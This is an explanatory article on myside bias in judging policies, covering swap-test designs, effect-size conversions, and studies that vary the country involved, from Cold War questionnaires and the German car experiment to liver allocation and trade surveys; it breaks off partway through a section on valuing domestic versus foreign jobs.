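# Myside bias in judging policies: how verdicts change with the country or side affected

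## What myside bias is and how a swap test detects it

Myside bias is the tendency to judge, produce or test evidence in a way that favours one's own prior opinion or one's own group. A voter shows it when she accepts a poll that puts her party ahead, then picks holes in the same firm's poll a month later because it puts her party behind. A citizen shows it when he calls an export ban prudent because his own country imposed it, but would call the same ban hostile if a rival had. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines the bias only in terms of prior opinions and attitudes. Work on parties and nations also includes the group, since the opinion usually comes from loyalty to a side.

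Myside bias overlaps with confirmation bias, and many writers treat the two as the same, but confirmation bias is broader. It is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that fit a hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis matters to the person. For example, someone who suspects that a hidden number is 3 will ask whether it is odd sooner than whether it is even, although both questions give the same information and nobody has a stake in the number 3. Myside bias requires a stake, and Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, tie it to opinions that people hold with conviction, meaning with emotional commitment and some investment of the self.

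Belief bias, which psychologists study mostly through logic problems, occurs when knowledge of the world interferes with judging whether a conclusion follows. One example is the argument that all living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things. The true conclusion makes the argument tempting, but it does not follow, because the premises could still hold if roses were not alive. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes one way to score the effect. Participants judge pairs of such arguments, one in which logic and believability agree and one in which they conflict. An answer counts as biased when a person gets the conflicting item wrong and the other right.

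Stanovich and Toplak distinguish belief bias from myside bias by the kind of belief involved. Belief bias concerns testable beliefs, such as the belief that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget. Myside bias concerns convictions, which tend to grow out of values or a worldview. An example is the view that Americans spend too much on health care, which statistics can inform but not settle. The tasks differ too. Logic problems usually come with instructions to accept the premises and set aside one's own opinions, which psychologists call decoupling, whereas people answering a question about a policy get no such instructions. The distinction is less clear when a logic problem has a political conclusion. In *The Bias that Divides Us*, a Quillette essay for general readers, Stanovich reports that liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognise a valid argument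 for legal marijuana as valid, and that the pattern reverses for a valid argument against abortion. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study of reasoning about abortion with consistent results.

The idea of myside bias grew out of studies of everyday argument that David Perkins and his colleagues ran in the 1980s. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, credit them with identifying the bias. Perkins wanted to know whether schooling teaches people to reason about ordinary social and political questions. It seemed to do very little, with students gaining about a tenth of a line of argument per year of education. As Perkins (2019) describes in *Learning to reason*, he chose issues that a teenager could argue from common knowledge and that had decent arguments on both sides. Participants gave a quick yes or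 no and then listed their thoughts, understanding that the aim was to think well about the issue, not to persuade anyone. In one experiment, twenty high-school students produced on average 3.45 arguments for the side they had picked and 0.73 for the other.

*Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (Baron, 1995) offers a partial explanation for this lopsidedness. College students made notes on the morality of early abortion, as if for a class discussion, and also graded notes by other, hypothetical students. Most gave better grades to notes that argued only one side than to notes that covered both, even when the one-sided notes opposed their own view. Students who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. Some of the bias, then, comes from people's belief that good thinking means arguing for one side, as an advocate would.

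Wolfe and Britt criticise counting arguments as a measure of bias, using the example of a million-dollar lottery meant to raise voter turnout. Someone deciding privately whether the lottery is a good idea should consider arguments for and against it, but someone writing an essay in its favour can properly give more and better arguments for it. Wolfe and Britt therefore call an essay biased only if it leaves out the other side altogether. Researchers still use the count. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026), for example, pairs it with a measure of how students divided their attention between information for and against their own position. But even in private reasoning the count has no benchmark. If there is more to be said for one side of a question, a fair-minded person will list more arguments for that side, and no experimenter can say exactly how many more is too many.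 Comparing two versions of one question avoids this problem, because a researcher can see that the answer changed without knowing which answer is right.

### The swap test

A swap test keeps a claim or policy the same and changes only the country, party or group in it. Suppose a polling firm asks 400 Norwegians about a fishing rule. Half read that Norway will close its waters to Icelandic trawlers for two years because a scientific survey found that the cod stock there had fallen by 40 per cent. The other half read that Iceland will close its waters to Norwegian trawlers for the same period and reason. Seventy per cent approve of the Norwegian closure and 50 per cent approve of the Icelandic one. The length of the ban and the fall in cod cannot explain the gap, since they were the same for both groups. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with 200 people in each group it would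 rarely produce a gap above ten points.

Psychologists often call this a matched-information design. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, base its logic on the principle of invariance from rational choice theory, which holds that a judgement should not change when only an irrelevant feature of the presentation changes. People violate the principle if they like a medical programme when they hear how many lives it saves but dislike it when they hear how many it loses. Research on sex discrimination uses the same logic when participants mark an identical essay under a man's or a woman's name. The logic holds only if the swapped feature is irrelevant, and most of the dispute over swap tests is about whether it is. For example, whether a country is justified in closing its waters may or may not depend on whether it is Norway or Iceland.

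Careful design can rule out some other explanations for a gap between verdicts. When Ditto and colleagues pooled experiments on American politics, they left out studies whose two versions matched only loosely, studies that asked for a general attitude rather than an evaluation of particular information, and studies that sampled only one political side. They required both sides so that they could compare liberals with conservatives, but the rule also helps distinguish myside bias from a shared opinion of one side. Suppose Icelanders answer the fishing question too. If they also think better of the Norwegian closure, then something about Norway, perhaps a reputation for good marine science, accounts for the gap in both countries. If each nation prefers its own closure, the gap follows the reader's side, as myside bias predicts.

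In the fishing example, each person reads only one version, so they have no reason to compare the two cases. Stanovich and West used this between-subjects design when they asked Americans about either a dangerous German car in the United States or a dangerous American car in Germany. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist of judgement, thought much of life resembles such an experiment. For example, people who read news of an Icelandic closure are not also shown a matching Norwegian one.

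In a within-subjects design, each participant judges both versions, which can change their answers. Someone who sees the two closures side by side notices that only the country differs. She may then judge them alike because she decides they deserve the same treatment, or because she does not want to look like a hypocrite. A gap that appears between groups but disappears when each person judges both versions therefore suggests a difference in treatment that people would not defend once they noticed it. A gap that remains is more likely to reflect a preference or belief they are willing to defend.

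Each design has drawbacks. A between-subjects test gives only a group's average gap, so it cannot identify which individuals are biased. The two groups may also use the rating scale differently, because each has its own standard of comparison. A within-subjects test gives every participant a score. In a Stanovich and West task described online in *Myside bias*, participants grade paragraphs on abortion, including one with four arguments against and none in favour and another with the reverse. For an opponent of abortion, the score is the grade for the first paragraph minus the grade for the second. However, a participant's first answer can influence the next.

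### What a gap can mean

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) showed each of 401 American online workers one of four typical results and asked whether it demonstrated bias. More than 90 per cent said yes for every result, including 98 per cent for the one in which people rated a study's methods more highly when its findings suited their politics. None of the four results concerned countries. Most people expect a reviewer of scientific work to be impartial, but it is much less clear that they expect a citizen to care as much about foreign fishermen as about those at home.

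The word "bias" is also ambiguous. Hahn and Harris (2014) quote a 1936 psychology textbook that defines a bias as a slant or bent of the mind, which need not be a mistake. Later psychologists mostly mean a departure from rational judgement, and the philosopher Neil Levy, in a review for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, calls myside bias a "supposed" bias. Whether a gap is an error depends on the standard used. Stanovich and Toplak use two standards. Epistemic rationality requires beliefs to match the world, and instrumental rationality requires actions to be the best means to a person's goals. The fishing gap could come from one or more of four sources, and whether it is an error by these standards depends on the source.

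A difference in verdicts could come from partiality. A Norwegian may prefer the Norwegian fishing closure because she gives more weight to the livelihoods of Norwegian crews, and she may say so openly. By the instrumental standard she makes no mistake, since the closure serves her goals. Whether her preference is ethically wrong depends on whether everyone's interests count equally or citizens have special duties to one another. But partiality cannot justify a different answer to a question that has nothing to do with interests, such as whether the cod survey was competent. She also cannot appeal to partiality while claiming to hold all states to one rule.

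She might instead have different prior beliefs about the two countries. Perhaps she thinks that Norwegian scientists count fish more reliably, or that Iceland has used conservation as a pretext before. If she has good grounds for these beliefs, her verdicts should differ, and ignoring what she knows would make her reasoning worse. Stanovich argues in his essay that scientists can reasonably trust a source less when its data clash with their prior beliefs, provided those beliefs rest on evidence. For example, a psychology professor who knows that intelligence is substantially heritable, but wishes it were not, may judge a new study in light of the knowledge but not the wish. Ditto similarly concedes that people who know little about a policy proposal can sensibly rely on the endorsement of a party they trust. Cases where that trust itself came from loyalty are harder to judge.

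Biased weighing of the same evidence is harder to defend. Both groups of Norwegians read about the same cod survey. If those who learned that Norwegian boats would be shut out rate the survey as shoddier because they dislike the conclusion it supports, they are applying two standards to one piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, allows a prior belief to influence what a person concludes, but it does not fix how strong the evidence is. Ditto holds that people should judge this strength at least partly by criteria independent of the conclusion. Someone who rated evidence only by its fit with her existing beliefs could never learn that she was wrong. One of Ditto's examples is an ambiguous mark on a ballot paper, which people accept as a vote for their own candidate and reject as a vote for the opponent.

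Of the four sources, this one can most plausibly be called an epistemic error. Proving that it operates in a given experiment is harder, and Stanovich and Toplak now think the field was premature in its early verdict that myside bias is irrational. Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) go further in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*. Across three studies, people who scored high on traits such as intellectual humility showed more myside bias, and also judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues interpret the bias in such people as a reflection of careful earlier thought. But the accuracy they report is for own-side arguments, so the same people may have misjudged the other side's.

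The remaining possibility is that nothing brought the other side to mind. A Norwegian who reads that Norway will close its waters may never think of the Icelandic crews who lose two seasons, yet think of Norwegian crews at once when Iceland closes its waters. She can overlook the Icelanders without holding a false belief or consciously caring less about them. Perkins's experiment suggests how easily people leave out arguments they could have thought of. When interviewers pressed his twenty students for more arguments, without any hint about content, the students added an average of 4.9 for the other side, and the other side's share of all arguments rose from 16 to 45 per cent. Only three of the twenty reversed their verdict, however, so missing arguments seldom explained why students held their opinions, at least in this small group and on issues that did not set one country against another.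 On a strict view of epistemic rationality, such an omission is an error, because the person could have found the relevant consideration with a moment's effort. On a view that allows for limited time and attention, it is a sensible way for someone answering a pollster to save effort, but a fault in a fisheries minister.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap, which is one percentage minus the other. Approval of 70 per cent against 50 per cent makes a gap of 20 points. (In relative terms approval is 40 per cent higher, so the two ways of speaking should not be mixed.)

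When participants rate policies on a scale, researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary around their average). If the Norwegian closure averages 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the Icelandic one averages 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

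The correlation r expresses the same thing on another scale. In a swap test it measures how closely the verdict follows the version a person read: 0 means that the version makes no difference, and 1 means that it determines the verdict completely. The 70-to-50 split in the fishing example corresponds to an r of about 0.20. For two groups of equal size, r converts to d by the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

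Ditto and colleagues found an average r of 0.245 across 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts this to a d of about 0.51. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the people who judged the version that suited their side rated it above the average rating given by people who judged the other version. Without any bias, the figure would be 50 per cent. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion divides evenly overall, the same r amounts to roughly 62 per cent approval for the version that suits a person's side and 38 per cent for the other.

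The conversion is not exact for every study because the right formula depends on the design, for instance on whether researchers ran a controlled experiment or compared only people from the two extremes of a scale (Pustejovsky, 2014, *Converting from d to r to z*). The 51 experiments include both between-subjects and within-subjects designs, so a d of 0.51 is best treated as approximate.

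## Experiments that change only the country

By the early 1960s, American psychologists were testing whether people judged the same act differently depending on whether the United States or the Soviet Union did it. Stuart Oskamp asked American university students for their opinions of similar or identical actions by the two governments. Such actions were easy to find because both powers had tested hydrogen bombs and armed friendly governments. Oskamp reported in 1965 that the students applied a double standard in favor of the United States. Many of them would probably have defended it by arguing that the Soviet government had worse intentions, so the same act meant something different.

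In *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, Oskamp and Hartry (1968) asked 320 college freshmen to rate 50 identical American and Russian actions. The students almost always rated the American actions favourably and usually rated the same Russian actions unfavourably, so for most actions, changing the country turned approval into disapproval.

Oskamp and Hartry had enough students to examine which kinds of act produced the gap. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. Warlike or hostile acts formed the main group for both countries. The three smaller groups for the United States had little in common with those for Russia, which suggests that students did not classify the remaining acts in the same way for both governments. The double standard was largest for warlike and competitive actions, fairly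 small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for actions that involved the free spread of information.

The gap was widest for acts where the two powers' interests clashed. If students had simply disliked Russia, it should have been about the same for every kind of act. An American arms build-up protected these students and a Russian one threatened them, while a Russian offer to talk was good for both sides. Partiality predicts this pattern, but so do differences in prior belief. A reader who isn't told whether a build-up is meant to deter or to prepare for an attack will decide from what she already thinks of the government. There is less to guess about when a government lets newspapers circulate. The gap may also be small there because nearly everyone approves of free information whoever provides it, so that both ratings are near the top of the scale and have no room to differ.

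Oskamp and Hartry also found that students became more neutral when they received information on both sides. The change was clearest in their opinions of American actions, especially warlike ones and those that expressed disapproval of other nations. This fits the idea that people often don't consider the other side's position until something brings it to mind. But the students may instead have changed their opinions because they learned something unflattering about American policy.

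A more basic difficulty with these questionnaires is that the same sentence can describe two different actions. The statement that a country has sent troops abroad, for example, covers both the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the American landing in Lebanon in 1958, which the Lebanese president had requested. Someone may have a good reason to judge the two differently. Because Oskamp chose things that both governments had really done, his students could draw on whatever they knew of the circumstances, so their ratings mix that knowledge with any bias.

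### A third country's view

Interest in the double standard lasted about as long as the Cold War. Richard Ashmore and colleagues ran an experiment on it in 1979, and Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, updated Oskamp's questionnaire just after the Soviet Union collapsed. They kept the statements that still applied, added several new ones, and gave parallel versions to American and French-Canadian university students. Both groups showed a double standard, and the Americans showed a stronger one. Gender, education and party generally made little difference.

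The French-Canadian students were citizens of neither superpower, so their double standard cannot be loyalty to their own country in the strict sense. It could be loyalty to an ally or to the Western side as a whole, or it could reflect a belief about Soviet conduct that they shared with the Americans, and that belief might have been correct. Whatever explains the Canadian gap probably explains part of the American one too. The extra gap among Americans is more likely to be bias in favour of their own nation, though American and French-Canadian students also differ in the news they read and the history they learn at school.

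A full test of whether the gap follows the reader's side would also need Soviet students, just as the fishing example needed Icelanders. Without them, the Cold War studies show that the gap existed and where it was widest, but not what caused it.

### The dangerous car

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, avoided most of this history by choosing road safety, a subject few people feel strongly about, and by supplying the relevant fact themselves. Their experiment has become the standard example of a swap test between countries.

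Each participant read one of two short passages. In one, a comprehensive study by the US Department of Transportation has found that "a particular German car" is eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and the department is considering recommending a ban on its sale in the United States. In the other, the US department has found the same about the Ford Explorer, a large American sport utility vehicle, and Germany's transport department is considering recommending a ban on its sale in Germany. The figure was real for the Explorer, but the German car was fictional.

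Participants then said whether the country should ban the sale of the car and whether the car should be allowed on that country's streets like any other. They answered each question on a six-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", with no midpoint. The following results count everyone who answered against the car, whether they were certain or only leaning.

| | German car in the US | Ford Explorer in Germany | Gap | Odds ratio | Approximate d |
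|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale | 78.4% | 51.4% | 27.0 points | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% | 34.5 points | 4.3 | 0.8 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of support in the two groups, where the odds are the share in favour divided by the share against. The odds are 78.4 / 21.6, or about 3.6, for banning the German car and 51.4 / 48.6, or about 1.06, for banning the Explorer. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The share in favour was about one and a half times as large for the German car, not 3.4 times as large.

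Odds ratios convert to Cohen's d if one assumes that behind each yes or no lies a degree of support that varies from person to person in a roughly bell-shaped way. The usual formula is

d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

For the ban, this is 1.23 × 0.55, or 0.68, and for the streets question it is 0.81. A slightly different assumption about the shape of the curve raises the figures to 0.75 and 0.91. The estimates ignore how strongly people answered, so the second decimal place means little. They are still well above 0.51, the average effect Ditto and colleagues found in experiments on American party politics, which is surprising for a question about foreign cars.

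Hohn's (2015) master's thesis, *Myside Bias in Probabilistic Ethical Decision Making*, which built on the experiment, reports that the differences were statistically significant. Gaps this large can be significant without many participants. Even if only 50 people had read each passage, the margin of error on the 27-point gap would be about 18 points in either direction, so the range would still exclude zero. Stanovich and West mainly wanted to know whether the gap would be smaller among more intelligent participants, and it was not.

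Fewer people would keep the car off the streets than would ban its sale, and the drop was larger for the Explorer (12 points) than for the German car (5 points). One explanation is that a person can sensibly want to stop new sales while letting existing owners go on driving. Another is that people who are unsure tend to say yes. A yes was against the car on the ban question but for it on the streets question, so this tendency would produce such a drop, and a larger one where people were less sure. Averaging the two questions cancels some of this effect. On average, about 76 per cent were against the German car and 45 per cent against the Explorer, and this 31-point gap is probably the fairest single figure for the experiment.

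### What changed along with the country

The fishing example earlier swapped two nations and changed nothing else. In the car experiment, at least four things differ between the passages: who makes the car, whose lives it endangers, which government is considering the ban, and whether the car has a name. Any of them could produce a gap in verdicts, and for an American reader most of them push the verdict in the same direction.

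One possible explanation is that Americans want to protect Ford because it is an American company. Marketing researchers use the term consumer ethnocentrism for the belief that buying foreign goods is wrong because it damages the home economy and costs jobs. A person who believes this has a reason to spare the Explorer but not a German import. Most people have this explanation in mind when they call the result myside bias.

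The people at risk also changed, since the German car kills Americans while the Explorer in Germany mostly kills Germans. A participant with no feelings about Ford might still want a ban more when it would save her neighbours. Many people would openly defend that kind of partiality, which differs from misjudging a car because of who built it. An American participant may also have supposed that few Germans drive large American vehicles, and therefore that a German ban would save few lives even if every Explorer were as dangerous as the passage said.

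The choice of regulator also matters. Some Americans may think that German road rules are none of their business. The scale gave them no way to say so, and people with no opinion who have to choose a side will split roughly evenly. The 51.4 per cent for a German ban is close enough to an even split to suggest such indifference. Indifference does not explain the answers about the streets, however, where about 61 per cent took the Explorer's side. Others may have suspected that the Germans wanted to shut out a competitor of Volkswagen and BMW. The American ban could have raised the same suspicion but apparently did so less often.

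The two versions also differed in whether they named the car. "A particular German car" could be any model, so participants had no experience of it to draw on. The Ford Explorer was one of the best-selling vehicles in the United States, and many participants must have ridden in one without coming to harm. Even without patriotism, that familiarity could have made the statistic harder to believe and the ban harder to accept. The name could also have had the opposite effect. In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres after a series of fatal rollovers, most of them in Explorers, and anyone who remembered that had reason to think the car dangerous. The naming therefore adds noise as well as a possible bias, and the size of either is unknown.

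The source of the evidence is the only feature that tends to make the gap harder to justify. An American department did the study in both passages. It has no obvious national motive to criticise an American car, so a careful reader should, if anything, trust that criticism more than its criticism of an import. Yet participants were more lenient towards the American car.

The result is still useful, because the gap is real and large, and it appeared without anyone mentioning patriotism to the participants. But the experiment measured verdicts on a policy, and people can reach different verdicts on two policies while treating the evidence the same way. A third question, asking how convincing participants found the department's study, would have helped a great deal. Concern for American lives can justify a stronger wish for a ban but, as with the cod survey, not a lower opinion of the study.

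### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement is to add the two missing combinations, the Explorer in the United States and the German car in Germany. The original experiment compared the German car on American roads with the Explorer on German roads, so it measured only the combined effect of changing the maker and the country. With all four combinations, comparing the two cars on American roads shows the effect of changing only the maker, and comparing the German car in the two countries shows the effect of changing only the victims and the regulator.

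The table shows the expected support for a ban in the missing conditions under some simple explanations. It holds fixed the 78 per cent support for banning the German car in the United States and the 51 per cent for banning the Explorer in Germany.

| If the gap comes from | Explorer in the US | German car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the maker alone | 51% | 78% |
| Concern for the people at risk alone | 78% | 51% |
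| Both, in equal parts | 65% | 65% |
| Alarm only when a foreign car endangers Americans | 51% | 51% |

Four conditions would still not separate the effect of the car's name from loyalty to its maker. Both predict that people will treat the Explorer leniently wherever it is driven, but not the anonymous German car. Eight conditions would separate them by also varying the name, with some versions saying "a particular American car" and others naming a well-known German model.

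To separate the effect of the regulator's nationality from that of the victims' nationality, researchers could tell participants that the US government is considering a ban on exporting the Explorer to Germany. The maker is still American and the people at risk are still German, but the US government now makes the decision. If support for a ban is higher than in the original German version, some of the leniency in that version came from reluctance to judge (or to trust) a foreign government.

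Adding German participants would be the most informative change. If their answers matched the Americans', the cause would probably be something in the passages themselves, such as the name. If Germans were instead harder on the Explorer, that could reflect loyalty to a car maker or concern for fellow citizens, so researchers would need to run the extra conditions in both countries to tell which.

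The obstacle is the number of people required. With 100 participants per condition, a comparison between two conditions has a margin of error of about 13 points. Testing whether the maker matters more on American roads than on German ones means comparing two such differences, which raises the margin to about 18 points. With 400 participants per condition, these margins are halved, but eight conditions then require 3,200 people in each country. That was a large sample for a university laboratory to recruit in 2008, though it is a modest one for an online survey firm today.

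### Livers for American and German children

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the car experiment, using the same passages with new participants. The closest study is Hohn's thesis, which applies the same American and German pairing to an organ transplant problem that Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein devised in the 1990s. This change removes the maker, the regulator and the brand name, leaving only the nationality of the people who could die.

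Hohn recruited 300 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that 100 children in the United States and 100 in Germany would die within a year without a liver transplant, and that 100 livers were available from a source outside both countries. In the scenario, transplants succeeded 80 per cent of the time in one country and 50 per cent in the other because their surgeons used different procedures. The United States had the better rate for 153 participants, and Germany did for 147. Participants then divided the livers between the two countries as they saw fit.

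The American children received 69.3 livers on average when they had the better chance, and the German children received 65.1 when they had the same better chance. The gap of about four livers is a d of 0.2, roughly a quarter to a third of the effect in the car experiment, and which version people read explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. The p-value was 0.044, but Hohn used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect may well be real, but this experiment is not enough to establish it.

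If x of the 100 livers go to the group with the 80 per cent survival rate, the expected number of survivors is 0.8x + 0.5(100 − x), or 50 + 0.3x. The average American-favoured answer saves 70.8 children and the average German-favoured answer 69.5, so national preference reduced the expected number of survivors by a little over one. Giving every liver to the group with the better odds would have saved 80. Many participants were reluctant to do that because they wanted to give both groups a chance, and this reluctance reduced the expected number of survivors far more than any bias between countries did.

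Hohn also included a problem that did not involve countries, in which a blood test divided 200 children needing kidneys into two groups with the same survival rates as in the liver problem. Participants gave about 71 kidneys to the group with the better odds. People who had read the liver version favouring Germany gave the German children 5.7 fewer organs than they later gave the corresponding kidney group. For people who had read the version favouring the United States, the difference was only 2.3. This looks more like reluctance to send livers to Germany than special generosity towards Americans. But the contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), and all participants saw the kidney problem later in the survey, after reasoning puzzles that might have changed how they approached it.

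Hohn also asked all participants about two versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. The gap between the American and German versions was almost ten livers among the 116 participants who chose to save the five both times, but there was no gap among the 90 who refused both times. Hohn calls the finding puzzling, and people who try to save the most lives would indeed be expected to care least about nationality. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

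Hohn's gap was much smaller than the gap over cars. If concern for American lives had produced most of the car result, a question about dying American children should have brought it out. This is some evidence that the maker, or the famous name, produced much of the car result. The evidence is not strong, because the liver problem also showed every participant both countries, with 100 children in each, whereas readers of the car passage had no German counterpart to weigh against their answer. Hohn's participants could see whom they were favouring, and their most common answers were an even split and giving everything to the group with better odds. People can apply either rule without considering nationality.

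Hohn chose Germany because, like the United States, it is a capitalist democracy, and he expected a larger gap if the other country were communist. The Cold War questionnaires suggest that he was right, but nobody has used the same task to compare an ally with a rival.

### Giving people a country to favour

All of these experiments use people's existing nationality, so the effects of loyalty are hard to separate from those of a lifetime of beliefs. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding partisan bias in judgments of misinformation*, instead kept the claims the same and changed the reader's side. They randomly assigned more than 600 American citizens to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and the participants believed that a frivolous personality quiz had sorted them. The participants then judged whether statements about the two countries were true. The statements covered subjects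 such as Nobel Prize winners and economic performance, and some flattered Spain while others flattered Greece.

The researchers measured how well a person tells true statements from false ones separately from how readily she accepts statements in general. A simple count of right answers would mix the two. Suppose a member of Team Spain accepts eight out of ten true statements that flatter Spain and four out of ten false ones. For statements that flatter Greece, she accepts six out of ten true ones and two out of ten false ones. By the standard calculation, she is equally good at telling truth from falsehood in both cases, but she accepts statements that flatter Spain more readily.

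Hubeny and colleagues found that being on a team did not affect people's accuracy, but people accepted claims in favour of their own team more readily than claims in favour of the other. Because people were assigned to teams at random, the two teams knew, on average, the same amount about Spain and Greece, so prior knowledge cannot explain the difference. Concern for the lives or jobs of fellow citizens cannot explain it either.

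An attachment only minutes old was enough to shift answers here, which makes it more believable that some of the gap over the Ford Explorer came from attachment to a side. But the result can't simply be applied to the Ford Explorer question. Participants had nothing to lose by agreeing that Spain has many Nobel laureates, and some may have treated the teams as a game in which they were supposed to cheer for their side. The statements were also matters of fact. Hubeny and colleagues did not test whether such a new allegiance would change what people want a government to do, which is what Stanovich and West asked about.

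## National surveys on trade, war and election interference

Political scientists use survey experiments to study how people's loyalties affect what they want a government to do. A polling firm questions thousands of people and randomly varies a sentence or two of what they read. Many of these surveys recruit people who resemble the country's adult population, so their results apply to citizens more safely than results from college freshmen do. The large samples also let researchers vary several details at once.

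### Who gains from a trade deal

For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) surveyed 2,350 Americans in December 2013, whom a polling firm had recruited at random from the whole population. Respondents read about a trade policy that the government was supposedly considering. One group read that it would eliminate American jobs and create jobs in the partner country, another that it would create American jobs and eliminate jobs in the partner country, and a third that it would create jobs in both. The researchers also varied the numbers. For example, one American might lose a job for every 1,000 people abroad who gained one, or the reverse. Respondents then rated the policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support) and wrote down what had gone through their minds.

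| | US loses jobs, partner gains | US gains jobs, partner loses | Both gain jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support (1 to 4) | about 1.6 | about 2.75 | about 2.75 |
| Comments favouring Americans or running down foreigners | 52.8% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| Comments favouring foreigners or running down Americans | 9.8% | 19.2% | 22.4% |

Mutz and Kim express their main result as 69 per cent more support when the United States gains, and the 1.6 in the table is calculated from that figure. The percentage is not very meaningful because it depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same four answers were numbered 0 to 3, support would be nearly three times as high when the United States gains. The gap of just over one point on a scale that spans three is a better measure. The published statistics for the two versions in which one country wins and the other loses convert to a Cohen's d of roughly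 1.2, more than twice the average that Ditto and colleagues found for party politics.

A gap this large is unsurprising, since the feature that changed was the one that matters most to people who care more about compatriots than foreigners. Many respondents said they did. One wrote, "Since I'm an American, I favor Americans working." Others sympathized with the foreigners who would lose their jobs but thought a country should look after its own people first. A few resisted this preference, including one who wrote of having to "consciously suppress tribalism". Respondents did not have to judge a study or a disputed fact, so the gap is much clearer evidence of partiality than of error.

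Mutz and Kim use the term compatriotism for favouring a trade policy more when one's own country gains. It was stronger among people who thought Americans were superior to other nations. Which country gained changed the chance of strong support about seven times as much at the top of the scale measuring this belief as at the bottom. But even people who rejected the idea of American superiority favoured the policy more when Americans gained.

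Some political theorists hold that citizens have special duties to one another, which would make favoring compatriots defensible. Mutz and Kim doubt that a sense of duty explains their result, because Americans who value the national group highly tend to oppose welfare spending on their poorer fellow citizens. This argument is suggestive at best, since a person can believe that the state owes its citizens a fair chance of work without believing that it owes them benefits.

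### Wanting to come out ahead

Unlike compatriotism, which concerns how much one's own country gains, a relative-gains preference concerns how much more it gains than the other country. People with this preference may turn down a deal that benefits everyone. Mutz and Kim illustrate the extreme case with an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives double. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that Ivan will lose both.

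The test for relative gains compares the two versions in which the United States gains. American jobs rise by the same amount in both, so someone who cares only about Americans should like them equally, while someone who also cares about foreigners should prefer the version in which both countries gain. On average, Americans rated the two versions about the same, with means of 2.78 and 2.74.

The average combines groups with opposite preferences. Months earlier, the respondents had completed a questionnaire on social dominance orientation, the degree to which a person thinks some groups ought to rank above others. Those in the lower half preferred the deal that helped both countries, while those in the upper half preferred the deal that put foreigners out of work. Half the sample had also said in the earlier survey that trade eliminates American jobs while creating jobs abroad, and they too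 preferred the deal that hurt the partner. This belief was almost uncorrelated with social dominance orientation, so the two results are largely separate.

Some of this may reflect what respondents believed about the policies rather than a wish to win. Mutz and Kim checked respondents' understanding and found they thought the United States gained more when its trading partner lost jobs than when the partner gained them, although the American gain was the same. People who are convinced that trade is a contest may doubt a promise that both sides will win, and so discount the American jobs it includes.

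Another weakness of the design is that the version that gives the United States a lead also puts foreigners out of work. A person who likes to win and dislikes doing harm therefore has reasons both to support and to oppose it. Equal averages could mean that most people are indifferent to foreigners, or that these two feelings roughly cancel. A follow-up study described below gives some support to the second possibility, because people who scored high on empathy were less keen on the deal that put foreigners out of work.

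In *Jealousy of Trade*, Imas, Madarász and Sarsons (2025) tried to measure the wish to exclude others separately from views on trade. American participants bid money for a one-off object made for the study. Each person bid in three situations, which differed only in how many of the other three participants (one, two or all) might be barred from buying it. Those who bid more when more people might be barred counted as having a preference for exclusion. The participants then gave their opinion of a 15 per cent tariff that would raise the price of $200 worth of imports to $230.

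People with a preference for exclusion were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the tariff. When the researchers added that the other country would find another buyer and suffer no harm, the difference shrank to about 2 points. Enjoying another country's loss would explain that drop, but a general liking for tariffs would not. However, the added text also said that the tariff would encourage American production. This raised support among people without that preference, so the two versions are hard to compare directly. Controlling for whether a person was a Democrat cut the 12-point difference to about 8. Still, the object in the auction had nothing to do with politics, so partisan opinions about trade probably did not produce the bids.

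### The price of a job at home

In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee (2020) tried to express the strength of compatriotism as an exchange rate. They put the same question to 2,000 Canadians in 2016 and compared their answers with those of Americans. The American data come from the 2013 survey of 2,350 people that Mutz and Kim used, so they do not independently confirm Mutz and Kim's result.

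The estimate works as follows. Suppose a person counts a job at home as 1 and a job abroad as some smaller amount, w. A policy that costs one job at home and creates N jobs abroad is then worth

wN − 1

and a policy that creates one job at home and costs N abroad is worth 1 − wN. A person likes the two policies equally when wN = 1, which means that w = 1/N. Researchers can therefore increase the number of foreign jobs until average support for the two policies is the same, and read off the weight.

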